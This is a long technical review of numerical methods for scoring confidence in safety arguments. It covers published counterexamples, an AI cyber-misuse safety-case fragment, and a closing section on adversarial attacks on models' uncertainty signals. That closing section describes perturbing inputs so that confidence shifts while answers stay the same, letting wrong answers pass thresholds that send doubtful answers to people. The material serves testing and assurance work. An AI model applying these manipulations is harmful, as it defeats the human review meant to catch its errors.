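Fusion behaves like adding up observations. Two separate eight-week trials without a failure combine to belief 0.889 and uncertainty 0.111, the same values the counting formula gives for 16 weeks without a failure. This is right if the trials were independent. If two departments analysed the same eight weeks, fusing their opinions this way would nearly halve the uncertainty without any new evidence. For dependent sources, Herd and colleagues recommend averaging fusion, in which two identical opinions combine to the same opinion.

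Conditional deduction requires the assessor to judge how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and how strongly if it is false. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues give every link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when the premise is true, and full disbelief when it is false. A premise with belief 0.8 then gives its conclusion a belief of 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. Even if the assessor has complete belief in all the evidence, the top claim gets a belief of only 0.86, because the links reduce it. With weaker and partly conflicting evidence, the top claim gets belief 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21.

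This makes doubt about the reasoning visible, which is an advantage over methods that score only the evidence, but it requires two extra judgements for every link. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that multiplication and the ordinary form of fusion assume independent evidence, and that real cases often violate this assumption when several measurements come from the same dataset or AI model. The sorter's case violates it too, since both claims rest on the same eight weeks.

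### Weighted averages

Yamamoto's method is the simplest of the twelve. The analyst rates each claim from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") through 0 ("unknown") to 2 ("strongly satisfied") and gives it a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The published rule for the parent claim is

P = sum of (Q × R × W)

where R is the rating and W the weight. Bloomfield and Rushby could not work out what Q means. Yamamoto's own case study doesn't use it, so in practice the parent's rating is the weighted average of the ratings below it. If the miss-rate claim gets a 2 and the hand-off claim a 1, with equal weights, the top claim gets 1.5. If the miss-rate claim has four fifths of the weight, the top claim gets 1.8.

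The hospital can't compare a rating of 1.5 with its release threshold of about 98%, because the rating is not a probability. Averaging the assessor's probabilities does give a percentage, 85%. But if the case needs both claims to be true, it can't be more likely to succeed than the weaker one, the hand-off claim, is to be true, which is 80%. Averages can hide a weak claim behind strong ones, and counterexamples rely on this.

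### Products and sums of doubts

When a conclusion needs all of its supporting claims, two short formulas are available. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each:

confidence = c1 × c2 × … × cn

It is exact if the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule defines doubt as 1 minus confidence and adds up the doubts:

confidence ≥ 1 − (d1 + d2 + … + dn)

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower limit is zero. The limit holds however the claims are related, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they write that this rule also assumes independence. Confidence is exactly at the limit when no two claims can be false at once. For the sorter, the doubts are 10% and 20%, so confidence is at least 70%. It is at most 80%, the confidence in the weaker claim. The product rule's 72% is near the bottom of that range.

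Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse of an advanced AI system. The claim was that developers could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rested on three smaller claims: monitoring would detect such attacks within a day, a revision of the safety case would follow within five days, and the system would be offline within one more day. Each smaller claim had its own evidence and its own sideclaim, a condition that the step depends on. The overall step also had a sideclaim, which brought the total to seven components.

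With illustrative inputs such as 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, the product rule gave an overall confidence of about 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then worked out that reaching 95% overall would require 99.27% confidence in each component by the product rule (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.952) and 99.29% by the sum of doubts. They thought such confidence would be extremely difficult to justify for any of the claims, and the fragment was only a small part of a full safety case.

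The same calculation for larger cases gives:

| Components | Overall at 99.3% each, product rule | Overall at 99.3% each, sum of doubts | Needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95.2% | at least 95.1% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 49.5% | at least 30% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | at least 0% | 99.995% |

A large safety case would not deserve confidence if it really needed 100 separate claims and each could fail on its own. But claims often fail together, for example because they rely on the same test data or the same team. If all 100 claims could be false only in the same circumstances, overall confidence would be 99.3%. So 99.3% confidence in each claim is compatible with anything from 30% to 99.3% overall, depending on how the doubts are related. Neither rule measures that relationship.

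Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. The rules always gave very low confidence in the top claim, and the shape of the argument made little difference to the result. They still value the rules as warning signs, because a single doubtful claim strongly affects the result.

### Choosing the rule to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby's replacement, published in December 2025, starts without numbers. Assessors first check that each claim follows logically from the claims below it. Critics then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubting a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. The developers have to resolve each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Only an argument that survives all this gets a score, so the score is not supposed to detect faulty reasoning. (This is also the core of their answer to critics who build counterexamples.)

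To begin the calculation, the assessor checks that the evidence for a claim can be used to distinguish a true claim from a false one, then estimates the probability that the claim is true given that evidence. One measure of how well the evidence distinguishes them is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the software testing example, the published probabilities are 98.53% and 33.07%, so correct software is only about three times as likely as faulty software to pass the tests, which makes passing weak evidence.

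At each step up the argument, the assessor combines the confidence in the supporting claims and multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim. The assessor can also multiply by a factor that reflects doubt about the inference itself. If confidence is 80% in a single supporting claim and 90% in the sideclaim, and the factor is 0.95, confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4%.

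The supporting claims combine in a new way. Bloomfield and Rushby represent each way the parent claim could be false as a point in a rectangle. Each supporting claim rules out some of these points, and the area it covers represents the confidence it provides. Four rules follow from how these areas are arranged.

**Diverse claims.** Suppose two claims eliminate doubts about the parent in different ways, as testing and automated code analysis might both show that a program contains no unreachable code. The area they cover together is the sum of the two areas minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice. If the claims are independent, the second covers the same share of the first one's area as it does of the whole rectangle, so the overlap is c1 × c2. Then

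confidence = c1 + c2 − c1 × c2 = 1 − d1 × d2

If testing gives 95% confidence and the analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure of the sideclaim that the two are independent and sufficient, the result falls to just under 90%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. The independence assumption matters most when the individual figures are low. Two claims at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

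**Partitioned claims.** Here each claim covers a separate part of the rectangle, such as one hazard or one operating condition. The assessor gives each part a weight w for its share of the total concern and judges confidence within that part only:

confidence = w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + … + wn × cn

Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. Weighting each confidence by its share of the risk gives 0.54 + 0.285 + 0.08, or 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence in a sideclaim reduces this to 89.6%.

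This is the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of the situations will occur. Suppose two thirds of the hospital's messages come from adults writing about themselves and one third from parents writing about their children. If an assessor is 90% confident that the sorter will handle an adult's message correctly and 60% confident for a parent's, their confidence for the next message is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6, or 80%. The weighted sum is the wrong rule if the figures instead mean 90% confidence that the sorter is safe for adults and 60% confidence that it is safe for children, because confidence that it is safe for both groups can't exceed 60%.

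**Contained claims.** If one claim rules out everything that another does, the second adds nothing, and confidence is the larger of the two figures. This would apply if the hospital presented a second analysis of half of its test messages as further support. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but the rule gives a cautious lower limit on confidence when claims that should be diverse may not be independent.

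**Cumulative claims.** Some claims make sense only if earlier ones hold. Confidence is then the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

confidence = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

The cyber misuse fragment has this form, because nobody can respond to an attack that monitoring has missed. After accounting for sideclaims, its three claims have probabilities of 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 21.8%. The new method gives the same result as the product rule, but it doesn't need to assume that the claims are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier claims as given.

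The sorter can be scored this way too. In the network above, the hand-off claim has an 86.4% probability if the miss-rate claim is true, and 0.9 × 0.864 gives 78%, which matches the network's result.

The same inputs of 90% and 80% have by now produced very different scores:

| How the two claims support the top claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed, any dependence | 1 − (0.1 + 0.2) | at least 70% |
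| Both needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.8 | 72% |
| Both needed, same doubt about the test messages | 0.9 × 0.864 | 78% |
| Separate situations with equal weight | (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 | 85% |
| One contained in the other | larger of 0.9 and 0.8 | 90% |
| Either is enough, same doubt about the test messages | 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.778 | 92% |
| Either is enough, independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 | 98% |

A company that wants to sell the sorter could reasonably argue for the last row, because a low enough miss rate meets the hospital's limit, and nurses will catch most of the mistakes if the hand-off works. The score would then be almost exactly at the hospital's threshold. But both claims rest on the same test messages, and allowing for that raises the doubt from 2% to nearly 8%. Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors who don't know how claims are related to try the alternatives and investigate further if the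 result changes much. The hospital would have to find out whether either claim is enough by itself, and then test the hand-off on new messages.

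## Searching for counterexamples to methods that score safety arguments

An assessor who has reproduced a method's worked example knows how the method works, but not whether to believe its figures. The inventors chose the example, so it is no surprise that it gives a sensible answer. The assessor should next look for counterexamples, which are cases that follow the method's own rules but produce implausible output.

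### How Graydon and Holloway searched

Graydon and Holloway kept as much of each published example as they could, including its structure, weights and rules for combining claims. Then they pushed one input to an extreme, for example by supposing that a crucial part had failed, and asked whether anyone could believe the result. Most methods leave many choices to the analyst, so keeping the published choices made it harder for inventors to blame a bad result on their critics. This protection is weaker for two of the methods, because Graydon and Holloway wrote a new safety argument for each in the method's style. One of the original examples was about security, which is outside their expertise, and they found the other too implausible to build on.

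A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often. It also doesn't refute the theory behind the method. Graydon and Holloway say they don't claim to have shown any error in the underlying probability theories.

How much a counterexample proves also depends on why the output is implausible. If the output is only counterintuitive, the intuition may be wrong. The counterexample is much stronger if the output breaks a limit that holds whatever the assessor believes. The most useful such limit is that a conclusion can't be more probable than the least probable claim that must be true for it to hold.

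Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. They found none for the other three because there was too little to test. The papers by Guiochet and colleagues and by Guo had no numbers to change. Hobbs and Lloyd published numbers, but Graydon and Holloway couldn't tell what some of the claims meant. One claim was that "application development information is available". The example allowed this to be 20% true even if the safety manual did not define the system's safe state, and it was unclear how true it had to be before development could go ahead. Rushby (2017) therefore overstated the result when he wrote in talk slides that the study had shown implausible results for "all the methods".

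### Strong evidence can hide a failure

The clearest counterexample concerns the method of Ayoub and colleagues. Their published example covers two hazards, which are dangerous states a system can get into. It gives each hazard three figures: belief that the hazard is under control (called support here), disbelief and uncertainty. It then averages these figures across the two hazards with equal weights.

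Graydon and Holloway extended the example to 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a formal proof supports the claim that engineers have eliminated the hazard, and that claim gets support of 0.8. The claim about the last hazard rests on other evidence and gets 0.815. The top claim, that all the hazards are under control, gets (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21, or 0.801.

Suppose someone typed the wrong premises into the proof software, so the proof for the twentieth hazard is worthless. Support for the claim about that hazard falls from 0.8 to 0.05, and disbelief rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Support for the top claim falls only to (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21, or 0.765. In another version, all the proofs are good, but operating records show that the last hazard has been occurring far more often than the limit allows. Support for the top claim is then 0.777.

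Ayoub and colleagues gave no exact rule for accepting an argument, but they rejected one version of their example because its uncertainty was very high relative to its support. The uncertainty is below 0.1 in all three versions here, so all three arguments would be acceptable.

This breaks the limit. If the top claim says that every hazard is under control, it can't deserve more support than the weakest hazard claim, which has 0.05, but the average is 15 times that. The problem grows with the size of the safety case. With 21 equally weighted hazards, a change in the support for one hazard claim moves the average by a twenty-first as much. With 100, the worthless proof would lower the average by less than 0.01.

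Three other methods hide failures in a similar way:

- Denney, Pai and Habli's example includes a pitot probe, which measures an aircraft's airspeed. Graydon and Holloway supposed that the probe was failing more often than the safety case allowed. Confidence in the top claim had been mostly "High", and it became mostly "Medium", with more than a third of the probability still on "High".
- Zeng and colleagues' example is engine software with four safety requirements. With very high confidence in all four, the method puts 98.8% of its belief in "very high" confidence overall. With very low confidence in one of the four, it still puts 97.3% there.
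- Duan and colleagues' example is an airport X-ray machine. A proof that the software is correct gets 95% belief, and a failed test gets 95% disbelief. Belief in the software claim is then 49%, but belief that the machine can't give anyone too much radiation is 90%, because the example treats working software and a timer interlock as alternatives.

Dempster's rule is meant for several sources of evidence about one claim, such as witnesses to the same event, where three can reasonably outvote a fourth. Zeng and colleagues use a version of it to combine the four requirements, even though meeting three of them can't make up for the engine software failing the fourth.

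The result for the X-ray machine is even odder when an inspection of the source code finds no problem. The inspection is fairly weak evidence, with 60% belief, but it raises belief in the software to 51% and in the machine's safety to 91%. Graydon and Holloway point out that a wrong compiler setting can turn correct source code into an unsafe program. A test could reveal this, but inspecting the source code or proving something about it could not. The inspection is therefore no reason to discount the failed test, and engineers should find out why it failed. Graydon and Holloway worry that people might use a good score to justify not investigating.

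These may be rare corner cases, and the method may be accurate enough otherwise, but nobody can show that without the kind of studies that Graydon and Holloway ask for. Even if the cases are rare, they matter because these methods fail when one thing has gone wrong among many that went right. A score would be most useful then, since an assessor hardly needs one when all the evidence is good.

### Scores that depend on how engineers count hazards

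Engineers can often describe the same dangerous states as one hazard or as several. The choice shouldn't affect confidence in safety if the system and the evidence stay the same. To test this, Graydon and Holloway took the version with the worthless proof and merged the first 19 hazards into one. They report that this reduced support for the top claim from 0.765 to 0.079, turning an acceptable argument into an unacceptable one.

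The figure of 0.079 is wrong because the study divided the total support by 21, the number of hazards before the merger. After the merger there are three hazards, with support of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, so the average is 1.665 / 3, or 0.555.

| Version of the example | Hazards | Published support | Recalculated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence good | 21 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Operating records contradict one claim | 21 | 0.777 | 0.777 |
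| One proof worthless | 21 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| One proof worthless, 19 hazards merged | 3 | 0.079 | 0.555 |

With the correct figure, the uncertainty is only 0.075, so the argument remains acceptable by Ayoub and colleagues' informal test. A weaker form of the objection still applies, since support drops from 0.765 to 0.555 just because someone drew up the list differently.

The same objection applies to Yamamoto's method, where it doesn't depend on a mistake. On his scale from −2 to 2, suppose nine hazards get a 2 and the tenth gets a −1 because the responsible engineer thinks it probably isn't under control. The average is 1.7. The top claim's rating is the average of that 1.7 and a 2 for the completeness of the hazard list, which is 1.85. If the engineers merge the nine hazards rated 2 into one, the top claim's rating drops to 1.25, which changes it from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied".

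Better weights would solve this particular problem, because the score doesn't change if a merged hazard keeps the combined weight of the hazards that went into it. But whenever the inventors gave weights for a list of hazards, they used equal ones, and their papers don't explain how to choose others. Equal weights make sense only if every hazard matters equally, which is rarely true. Even with good weights, strong evidence can still hide a failure, since the average would stay at 0.765 with one claim at 0.05.

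Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite fault. It multiplies the hazards' scores, so small doubts compound quickly. Suppose there are 20 hazards, and the assessor is certain that 4 are under control, has very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about 3. The result is that the system is acceptable "with very low confidence". The result is the same when 19 hazards are certainly under control and there is practically no evidence about the last one. Graydon and Holloway count this among the methods that hide failures, but here ordinary doubts hide the failure, rather than strong evidence.

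This counterexample is weaker than the others because the method doesn't break any limit. Twenty independent claims at 90% each give only 12% confidence that all are true. Someone could defend the low score by saying that engineers are too confident about systems with many hazards. But any threshold that rejects the system with the unsupported claim also rejects the one with ordinary doubts, so the score can't help a regulator choose between them. Barrett and colleagues found the same effect in their AI safety case and expected it to get worse for a complete case. They suggested that it might be smaller in arguments with several diverse lines of support.

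### Ignoring the hazards that nobody listed

Zhao and colleagues' example argues that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This obviously depends on whether there are other hazards. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the method gives 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway changed only the first figure:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
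|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

So an assessor who is practically certain that the engineers have missed some hazards should still be 86% confident that the system is safe. (Bloomfield and Rushby quote the lowest input as 0.01%, but the study's appendix has 0.1%. The output would be 86.4% either way.)

The cause is one of the example's probability tables. An incomplete list lowers confidence only if more information about hazards was obtainable, and then only 20% of the time. The published results imply a 20% chance that such information was obtainable, so an incomplete list can reduce the original 90% confidence by at most 4% of its value (20% of 20%). The appendix instead lists an 85% chance, which would have lowered the last result to 74.7%.

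Zhao and colleagues called this table "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it in practice, so a defender could fairly say that the counterexample refutes only a placeholder. If an incomplete list always undermined the argument, the lowest figure would be 0.09% instead of 86.4%. But the method then depends on analysts making up a table for every step, and an analyst who copies the only published example gets 86.4%.

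### Losing information before the calculation starts

Sometimes a method's arithmetic is correct but its inputs leave out what matters. Nair and colleagues' example uses four questions to judge whether a hazard log, the record of a system's known hazards, is trustworthy. Did someone other than its author verify it? Can a named manager confirm this? Are there attendance records for the hazard workshops? Is there information on the staff's competence?

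Graydon and Holloway imagine two safety engineers who are well known to be incompetent. One writes the log and the other verifies it. A manager has documented that they work independently, and there are records of their attendance. Their long history of incompetence counts as information about their competence. The answer to all four questions is therefore "absolutely", so the method assigns very high confidence to the log.

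Nair and colleagues defended their method by citing properties of the underlying theory. One of these is that if every input has the same grade, the result has that grade too, which guarantees the wrong answer in this case.

The example also weakens the argument that numerical methods are better because they are systematic. Two analysts who used the same records to answer these four questions would probably agree, but both would be wrong. Graydon and Holloway note that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable but measure nothing. Written reviews without numbers can also be systematic.

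The manual of the SERENE project, a 1999 guide to modelling safety with Bayesian networks, has a subtler problem. One of its patterns describes how often a system fails, separately describes how severe its failures are, and then combines the two. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities, but paired them differently. Multiplying each frequency by its severity gives the expected loss:

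| Frequency of failure | Severity, first system | Expected loss | Severity, second system | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | | about 1.01 | | about 1,000,000 |

The second system is nearly a million times as risky, but both get the same safety score. (The study gives the first total as 10, which understates the difference tenfold.) The manual doesn't say how to combine frequency and severity, so Graydon and Holloway had to supply a formula. Their choice doesn't affect the result, because the pattern's inputs are identical for the two systems and any formula would give both the same score. The remedy is to calculate the expected loss for each type of failure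 before adding up the losses.

### What the study concluded

Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without strong and direct evidence that the scores are trustworthy, there is "no plausible justification" for relying on any of these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy or keep running. This conclusion rests on the lack of evidence for the methods, and the counterexamples are additional support. It therefore covers all twelve methods, including the three without counterexamples, and the mistakes in the study's arithmetic don't affect it.

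In the example with 21 hazards, an assessor could list the claims whose evidence had failed. The list would have one entry, and it would be more useful than a score of 0.765. The counterexamples therefore make it hard to accept the defense, sometimes offered for these methods, that assessors need some way to judge confidence and nothing better is available.

### Can a logical check come first?

The most detailed reply comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who wanted to show that these counterexamples don't apply to their new method. They first concede that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to a single weak claim among many. For instance, if 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, their equally weighted average is 90.5%.

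They reply that nobody would calculate it, because the logical check comes first. Reviewers surely wouldn't accept a claim held at 5%, so the case would go back to its developers. It would also go back if there were unresolved evidence against a claim.

On the incomplete list of hazards, their formula does well even without the check, and it improves on the method of Zhao and colleagues. They treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim and multiply the confidence in the other claims by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence in the other claims, the result is 89.9% if confidence that the list is complete is 99.9%, 76.5% if it is 85%, and 0.09% if it is 0.1%.

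Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how engineers count hazards. To illustrate the objection, they take one claim at 95% and another at 50%, which average 72.5%. If ten smaller claims at 95% replace the first, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, saying that a good argument divides naturally into parts and that confidence in each part depends on how the argument is divided. For example, if someone splits a test campaign into ten smaller ones, each deserves less confidence than the whole.

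That is true when people split up the evidence, but in the counterexamples they split up the claim. If an assessor is 95% confident that ten hazards are all under control, they must be at least 95% confident that each one is. To keep the average at 72.5%, their confidence for each hazard would have to fall to about 75%.

Their own formula gives a better answer, because it weights each part by its share of the risk. If the first claim carries half the weight, its ten parts should carry a twentieth each. The score is then 10 × 0.05 × 95% + 0.5 × 50%, which is still 72.5%. The objection therefore applies to equal weights, not to the formula in general, if assessors can estimate the shares of risk.

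### How much the logical check has to do

The reply relies on the reviewers, rather than the score, for nearly all the protection. If the reviewers notice the wrong premises in the worthless proof, they send the case back and nobody calculates a score. If they don't notice, the assessor gives the claim the same 0.8 as the others, and the score is 0.801. The score doesn't help in either case. However, no formula can detect a flaw that nobody has noticed, and in the counterexamples the assessor always knows about the flaw.

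Reviewers also accept some claims with hesitation. Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are useful here, because logic alone can't express that one accepted claim is weaker than another. The numbers help if somebody looks at each one, but the overall score can still hide the weak claim. Suppose a safety case needs 20 claims, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 80% in the other. The average is 98.05%, just above the threshold of about 98% that the hospital set for its message sorter. But confidence that all 20 claims are true can't be higher than 80%.

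The hospital would also have to know how often reviewers miss a serious flaw. Suppose that out of 1,000 safety cases, 100 contain a flaw that makes the system unsafe, and the other 900 systems are safe. The reviewers pass all the safe ones and find 80% of the flaws. They pass 920 cases, and 20 of these systems, or 2.2%, are unsafe. This alone would put confidence just below the hospital's threshold. If the reviewers find only half the flaws, 5.3% of the systems they pass are unsafe. A score of 99% would then be far too high, unless the assessor had allowed for mistakes in the review.

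Bloomfield and Rushby give no such error rate in their reply. They explain what reviewers should do with a bad claim but don't show that reviewers usually do it. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, write that many methods exist for assessing confidence but that little is known about how people use them.

The literature on this dispute contains some anecdotal evidence that careful readers miss errors. Graydon and Holloway divided by the wrong number of hazards, and the mistake remained after feedback from the colleagues and NASA reviewers they thank in their report. Bloomfield and Rushby, who discuss the same group of examples, don't mention the mistake, and they misquote one of the study's other figures. These are numerical errors, and finding a gap in an argument is a different skill, but they are still a reason not to assume that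 expert review catches nearly everything.

Reviews can also fail together when one person does many of them. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) wrote a safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, and recorded who had approved each piece and when. A program that searched for suspicious approvals found that a reviewer called Jane Green had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved nearly all the other verification reports, so doubting her work cut confidence in the top claim by about 68%.

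Hobbs and colleagues use their confidence figures as starting points and look at how much the result changes. This is more modest and easier to defend than treating the figures as accurate. It also fits Bloomfield and Rushby's method, because a case that relies on a logical check should at least identify the people whose mistakes would do the most damage.

### Methods designed to pass

Other researchers have tried to prevent these failures by changing the calculation. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, attribute many of them to Bayesian networks requiring the analyst to specify how likely the conclusion is when one of its premises is false. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and they let a conclusion keep a high score after a crucial premise has failed.

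Their own method leaves these cases out. It calculates only a lower limit on confidence, from the cases in which all the premises are true, so the limit is zero if one premise is certainly false. They also require the safety case to pass several checks on its form before the calculation. Nešić and colleagues tried the changes that Graydon and Holloway had made to the older examples, and report that their results shifted as expected.

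This is encouraging, but the method's designers already knew the counterexamples, so passing new ones would be better evidence. A lower limit can also be much too low. Adding premises to an argument can only reduce the probability that all of them are true, so a large but ordinary safety case may score near zero, as it does with Cyra and Górski's method.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, use no numbers and instead mark each claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence clearly supports or contradicts it, the interpretation of that evidence is uncontroversial, and its source and the methods behind it are trustworthy. Assessors may also assume a claim if someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain,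 the conclusion is uncertain no matter how good the other evidence is.

Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. It found cracks about as well as experts who looked at the same photographs. But nobody had ruled out that experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remains uncertain.

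Under these rules, strong evidence can't hide a failure, but a trivial doubt has the same effect on the top claim as a devastating one. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument with unresolved doubts. They have not yet tested the approach on real safety cases, where there may be thousands of claims and it could be hard to get any answer except "uncertain".

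They also show how to turn their rule into a probability, though they warn against doing so because the result would look too precise. With 90% confidence in the supporting claims and 0.1% in the justification, the formula gives 50%, which they interpret as complete ignorance. Bloomfield and Rushby's product gives 0.09% for the same inputs. The two results are compatible if the product is a lower limit on what to believe. A conclusion may still be true even when the argument for it fails and no longer gives a reason to believe it.

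### Extreme cases to try on any method

Graydon and Holloway suggest evaluating a new method first on the extreme cases they used. The table applies these cases to the hospital's message sorter and adds a check for double-counted evidence. It assumes that the safety case holds only if all of its claims are true.

A method that fails one of these tests needs to be corrected or used only where that failure can't affect the release decision. Passing them all shows that a method has avoided some known mistakes, but not that its figures are accurate. The last test also includes a good safety case, because a method that always gave a figure of 0% would pass several of the tests.

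| Test | Example for the message sorter | What a sound method should give |
|---|---|---|
| Refute one claim | A trial shows that the hand-off to nurses doesn't work | 0%, however good the other evidence is |
| Divide a claim differently | The hospital reports the same test results for ten groups of patients instead of one | The same score as before |
| Distrust the list of hazards | The assessor is almost certain that the hospital has overlooked other ways to harm patients | No more confidence than the assessor would have without the safety case |
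| Keep the records but make their content bad | Full records exist for the doctors who judged the test messages, and they show frequent mistakes | A lower score than with good records |
| Pair frequencies and severities differently | Sorter A often delays sore throats and rarely heart attacks, and sorter B does the reverse | A higher score for sorter A |
| Add weak support after a failed test | The sorter fails a live trial, and then a brief inspection of its software finds nothing wrong | A score below the one before the trial, until someone explains the failure |
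| Use evidence from another system | The test results come from a different model | No support from those results |
| Count evidence twice | Two departments submit reports on the same test | The same score as with one report |
| Compare small doubts with one failure | Twenty claims have 99% confidence each, and then one of them falls to 0% | Between 80% and 99% at first (82% if the claims are independent), then 0% |

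## Adversarial tests of a model's uncertainty about its own outputs

An AI model can attach a confidence figure to every answer, so a tester can use software to search thousands of cases for counterexamples, whereas a safety case gets a single score and any counterexample has to be built by hand. It is also harder to say when a model's confidence is implausible. Even a well-calibrated model makes a few confident mistakes, so one by the hospital's message sorter is not a counterexample. A better sign of trouble is that someone can change the confidence a lot without changing the answer.

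The tester makes small changes to the input and, among those that leave the model's answer unchanged, looks for the ones that shift the model's confidence most. Because the answers stay the same, accuracy does too, so an accuracy test doesn't detect these shifts.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The system accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Normally it accepts 800 answers, of which 8 are wrong. Then an attacker raises the model's confidence on 60 more of the wrong answers:

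| | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Higher confidence on 60 wrong answers | 860 | 68 | 7.9% | 90% |
| The same, plus lower confidence on 300 right answers | 560 | 68 | 12.1% | 90% |
| No threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 90% |

In the third row, the accepted answers are less reliable than if the system had no threshold. People still catch 32 errors, but they have to review 440 answers to do it.

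### The signals under test

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". (The capital is Canberra.) There are five common ways to get a confidence figure for that answer:

- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The probability of "Sydney" can serve as the confidence.
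- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model how sure it is, and it writes "90%". In a variant called P(True), software asks the model whether its answer is true and reads off the probability of the token "True".
- **Agreement between samples.** Software asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the answers, and measures how often they agree.
- **Probes.** A small classifier reads the model's internal states, the numbers it calculates while processing the text. Its developers train it on answers that people have already labelled right or wrong.
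- **Bayesian or ensemble spread.** A Bayesian model works with a range of plausible parameters instead of one fixed set, and an ensemble consists of several separately trained models. If their predictions differ widely, confidence is low.

### Attacks on stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest of these to obtain because it requires no access to the model's internals. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used software to search for small changes to questions, such as synonyms and typos, that lowered the model's stated confidence. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning. On GPT-4o, the more effective of two attacks lowered confidence on 47% of the questions, by about 12 percentage points where it worked.

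This attack changed a quarter of the answers that had been right, so an accuracy test would have revealed it. It also lowered confidence, which sends more answers to a person. That takes more time but doesn't let extra errors through.

Two other results are more worrying for anyone who relies on stated confidence. Ordinary attacks, designed only to make models answer wrongly, reduced accuracy but lowered confidence by at most 5%. Confidence ought to fall when more answers are wrong, but Obadinma and Zhu count its stability as robustness. They also deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important. The models' answers changed more as more words were deleted, but even with most of a question gone, their average confidence was within 15% of its starting value. The models in that experiment, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3, are several generations old, so a tester would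 have to repeat it on a current model, which would take few resources.

### Attacks on Bayesian models

A Bayesian model's uncertainty comes from many plausible sets of parameters, which might make it harder to fool. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, tested this on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They also gave it letters from A to J, which it was bound to misread because it can only answer with a digit. Its uncertainty was normally low for digits and high for letters, so discarding the most uncertain images removed most of the letters.

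Small changes to the images raised the uncertainty for digits and lowered it for letters until the two were almost equal. Accuracy among the images that passed the filter then dropped sharply at every cutoff. Lowering the uncertainty was harder than raising it, which is mildly reassuring because errors pass the filter when their uncertainty is too low.

The experiment shows that Bayesian methods don't automatically protect against attacks, but it is weak evidence about large models because the network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. In another experiment, with a network that predicts wine quality, attackers who had the training data but didn't know the network's design moved its predictions almost as far as attackers who knew everything, so keeping the design secret may not help much.

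### Moving the confidence without touching the answer

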